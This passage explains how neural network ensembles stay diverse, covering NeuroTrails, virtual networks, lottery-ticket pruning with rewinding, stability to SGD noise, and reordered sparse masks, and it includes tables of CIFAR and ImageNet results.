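Solutions can also be kept distinct without using different inputs. *NeuroTrails* (2025) describes a network whose early layers are shared and whose later layers split into several heads, each with its own random starting weights. Most of the possible connections are missing, and training repeatedly removes weak connections and tries new ones. On CIFAR-100, a network with three heads reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for an ensemble of three full networks, and needed about half the computation of a single full network for each prediction. In a language model with 350 million weights, the method reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error where lower is better) of 20.7, compared with 22.8 for one model and 21.3 for an ensemble of three.

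The members have to separate early enough in the network for their predictions to differ substantially. When Havasi and colleagues shared two of a network's three groups of layers and separated only the last, the members' predictions varied more than with fully shared layers but were still strongly correlated.

Gains may also come from sources other than variety. In *Virtual neural networks*, Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) build a small number of ordinary networks, divide each into blocks, and assemble up to hundreds of "virtual" networks by picking each block at random from one of the originals. Two networks of ten blocks would allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. All the virtual networks train together on the same input. They disagreed less than the members of a deep ensemble with the same number of weights, yet the virtual ensemble was more accurate. Hurtik and colleagues argue that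 the ensemble is more robust because each block has to work with many different neighbors.

### Pruned subnetworks and lottery tickets

Subnetworks also help explain when a run commits to a basin. Researchers can often prune, or remove, 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy if they then train it a little more. Training such a sparse network from scratch usually works less well. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, under which a randomly initialized network already contains a sparse subnetwork that could reach full accuracy if trained alone. They called such subnetworks winning tickets.

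Frankle and colleagues searched for these subnetworks by pruning and rewinding:

1. Train the full network to step k and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved values from step k.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network until it is sparse enough.

They removed 20% of the remaining weights per round, except in the ImageNet networks, which they pruned in a single round. They then repeated their instability analysis on each subnetwork, copying it at step k.

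When rewound to step 0 (k = 0), the subnetworks of the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks fell short of full accuracy, and there were large barriers between their copies. Giving the surviving weights new random starting values worked about as well as this. When the subnetworks were rewound to a slightly later step, their copies ended in the same basin, and the subnetworks reached full accuracy at about the rewinding step where this began.

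| Network | Full network's accuracy | Subnetwork's accuracy with k = 0 | Subnetwork becomes stable | Full network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

The ResNet-20 subnetwork kept 16.8% of the weights and the VGG-16 subnetwork only 1.5%. Sparse networks settled on a basin at least as early as full networks, and much earlier on ImageNet.

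A lower learning rate early in training had a similar effect to rewinding. With a tenth of the usual learning rate, a ResNet-20 subnetwork with 8.6% of its weights was stable from initialization and reached 89.0% accuracy, against 88.8% for the full network. The lower rate also reduced the full network's accuracy by about three points. With a long warm-up, a VGG-16 subnetwork with 1.5% of its weights was stable from initialization and reached 93.2%, against 93.4% for the full network.

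#### Why would stability matter for accuracy?

Changing the SGD noise does not make full networks less accurate, but it may hurt the accuracy of a pruned network. The mask, which is the choice of weights to keep, comes from the end of one particular run, and it may no longer fit if retraining leads to a different basin.

The link between stability and accuracy also holds only for a range of sizes. In ResNet-20, subnetworks became stable and fully accurate at the same rewinding point when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained. When more than 80% remained, even random pruning gave full accuracy. Below 13.4%, no subnetwork reached full accuracy from any rewinding point that Frankle and colleagues tried. This correlation does not prove that stability causes accuracy.

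Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested the idea that a mask has to match the basin. They took the mask from one network and used it to train a second network with different starting weights, which usually works badly. Because networks can differ in the order of their units, they matched the hidden units of two fully trained networks and reordered the mask to fit. The reordered mask performed better than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its advantage grew as the networks became sparser, although on ImageNet it still performed clearly worse than the winning ticket.

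Matching alone was not enough, because neither the reordered masks nor the winning tickets worked well from the initial weights. Both improved when training started from a later step, up to a point. This fits the idea that the starting weights have to be partly trained before the basin is determined.

Adnan and colleagues also found almost no barrier between a full network and its own winning ticket. Averaging weights shrinks the activations, so they first rescaled the hidden units of the networks on the line between the two. This correction makes the test easier to pass than the usual one, and earlier researchers who did not use it reached the opposite conclusion.

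Winning tickets provide little variety. The table shows ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-100, each a ResNet-20 four times the standard width with 90% of its weights removed.

| How the five networks were made | Average accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mask and same early weights (winning ticket) | 75.35% | 75.99% | 11.7% |
| Original mask, new starting weights | 71.05% | 76.15% | 29.0% |
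| Reordered mask, new starting weights | 72.48% | 77.85% | 27.8% |
| Each network trained and pruned separately | 74.46% | 79.27% | 25.9% |

The winning tickets had the best individual accuracy, but ensembling them added only 0.6 points. The networks with reordered masks were almost three points less accurate on average but made a better ensemble. The winning tickets all started from the same early weights, and their predictions stayed close together for the rest of training. Sparsity does not explain the difference between the ensembles, because every network in the table had the same share of its weights pruned.
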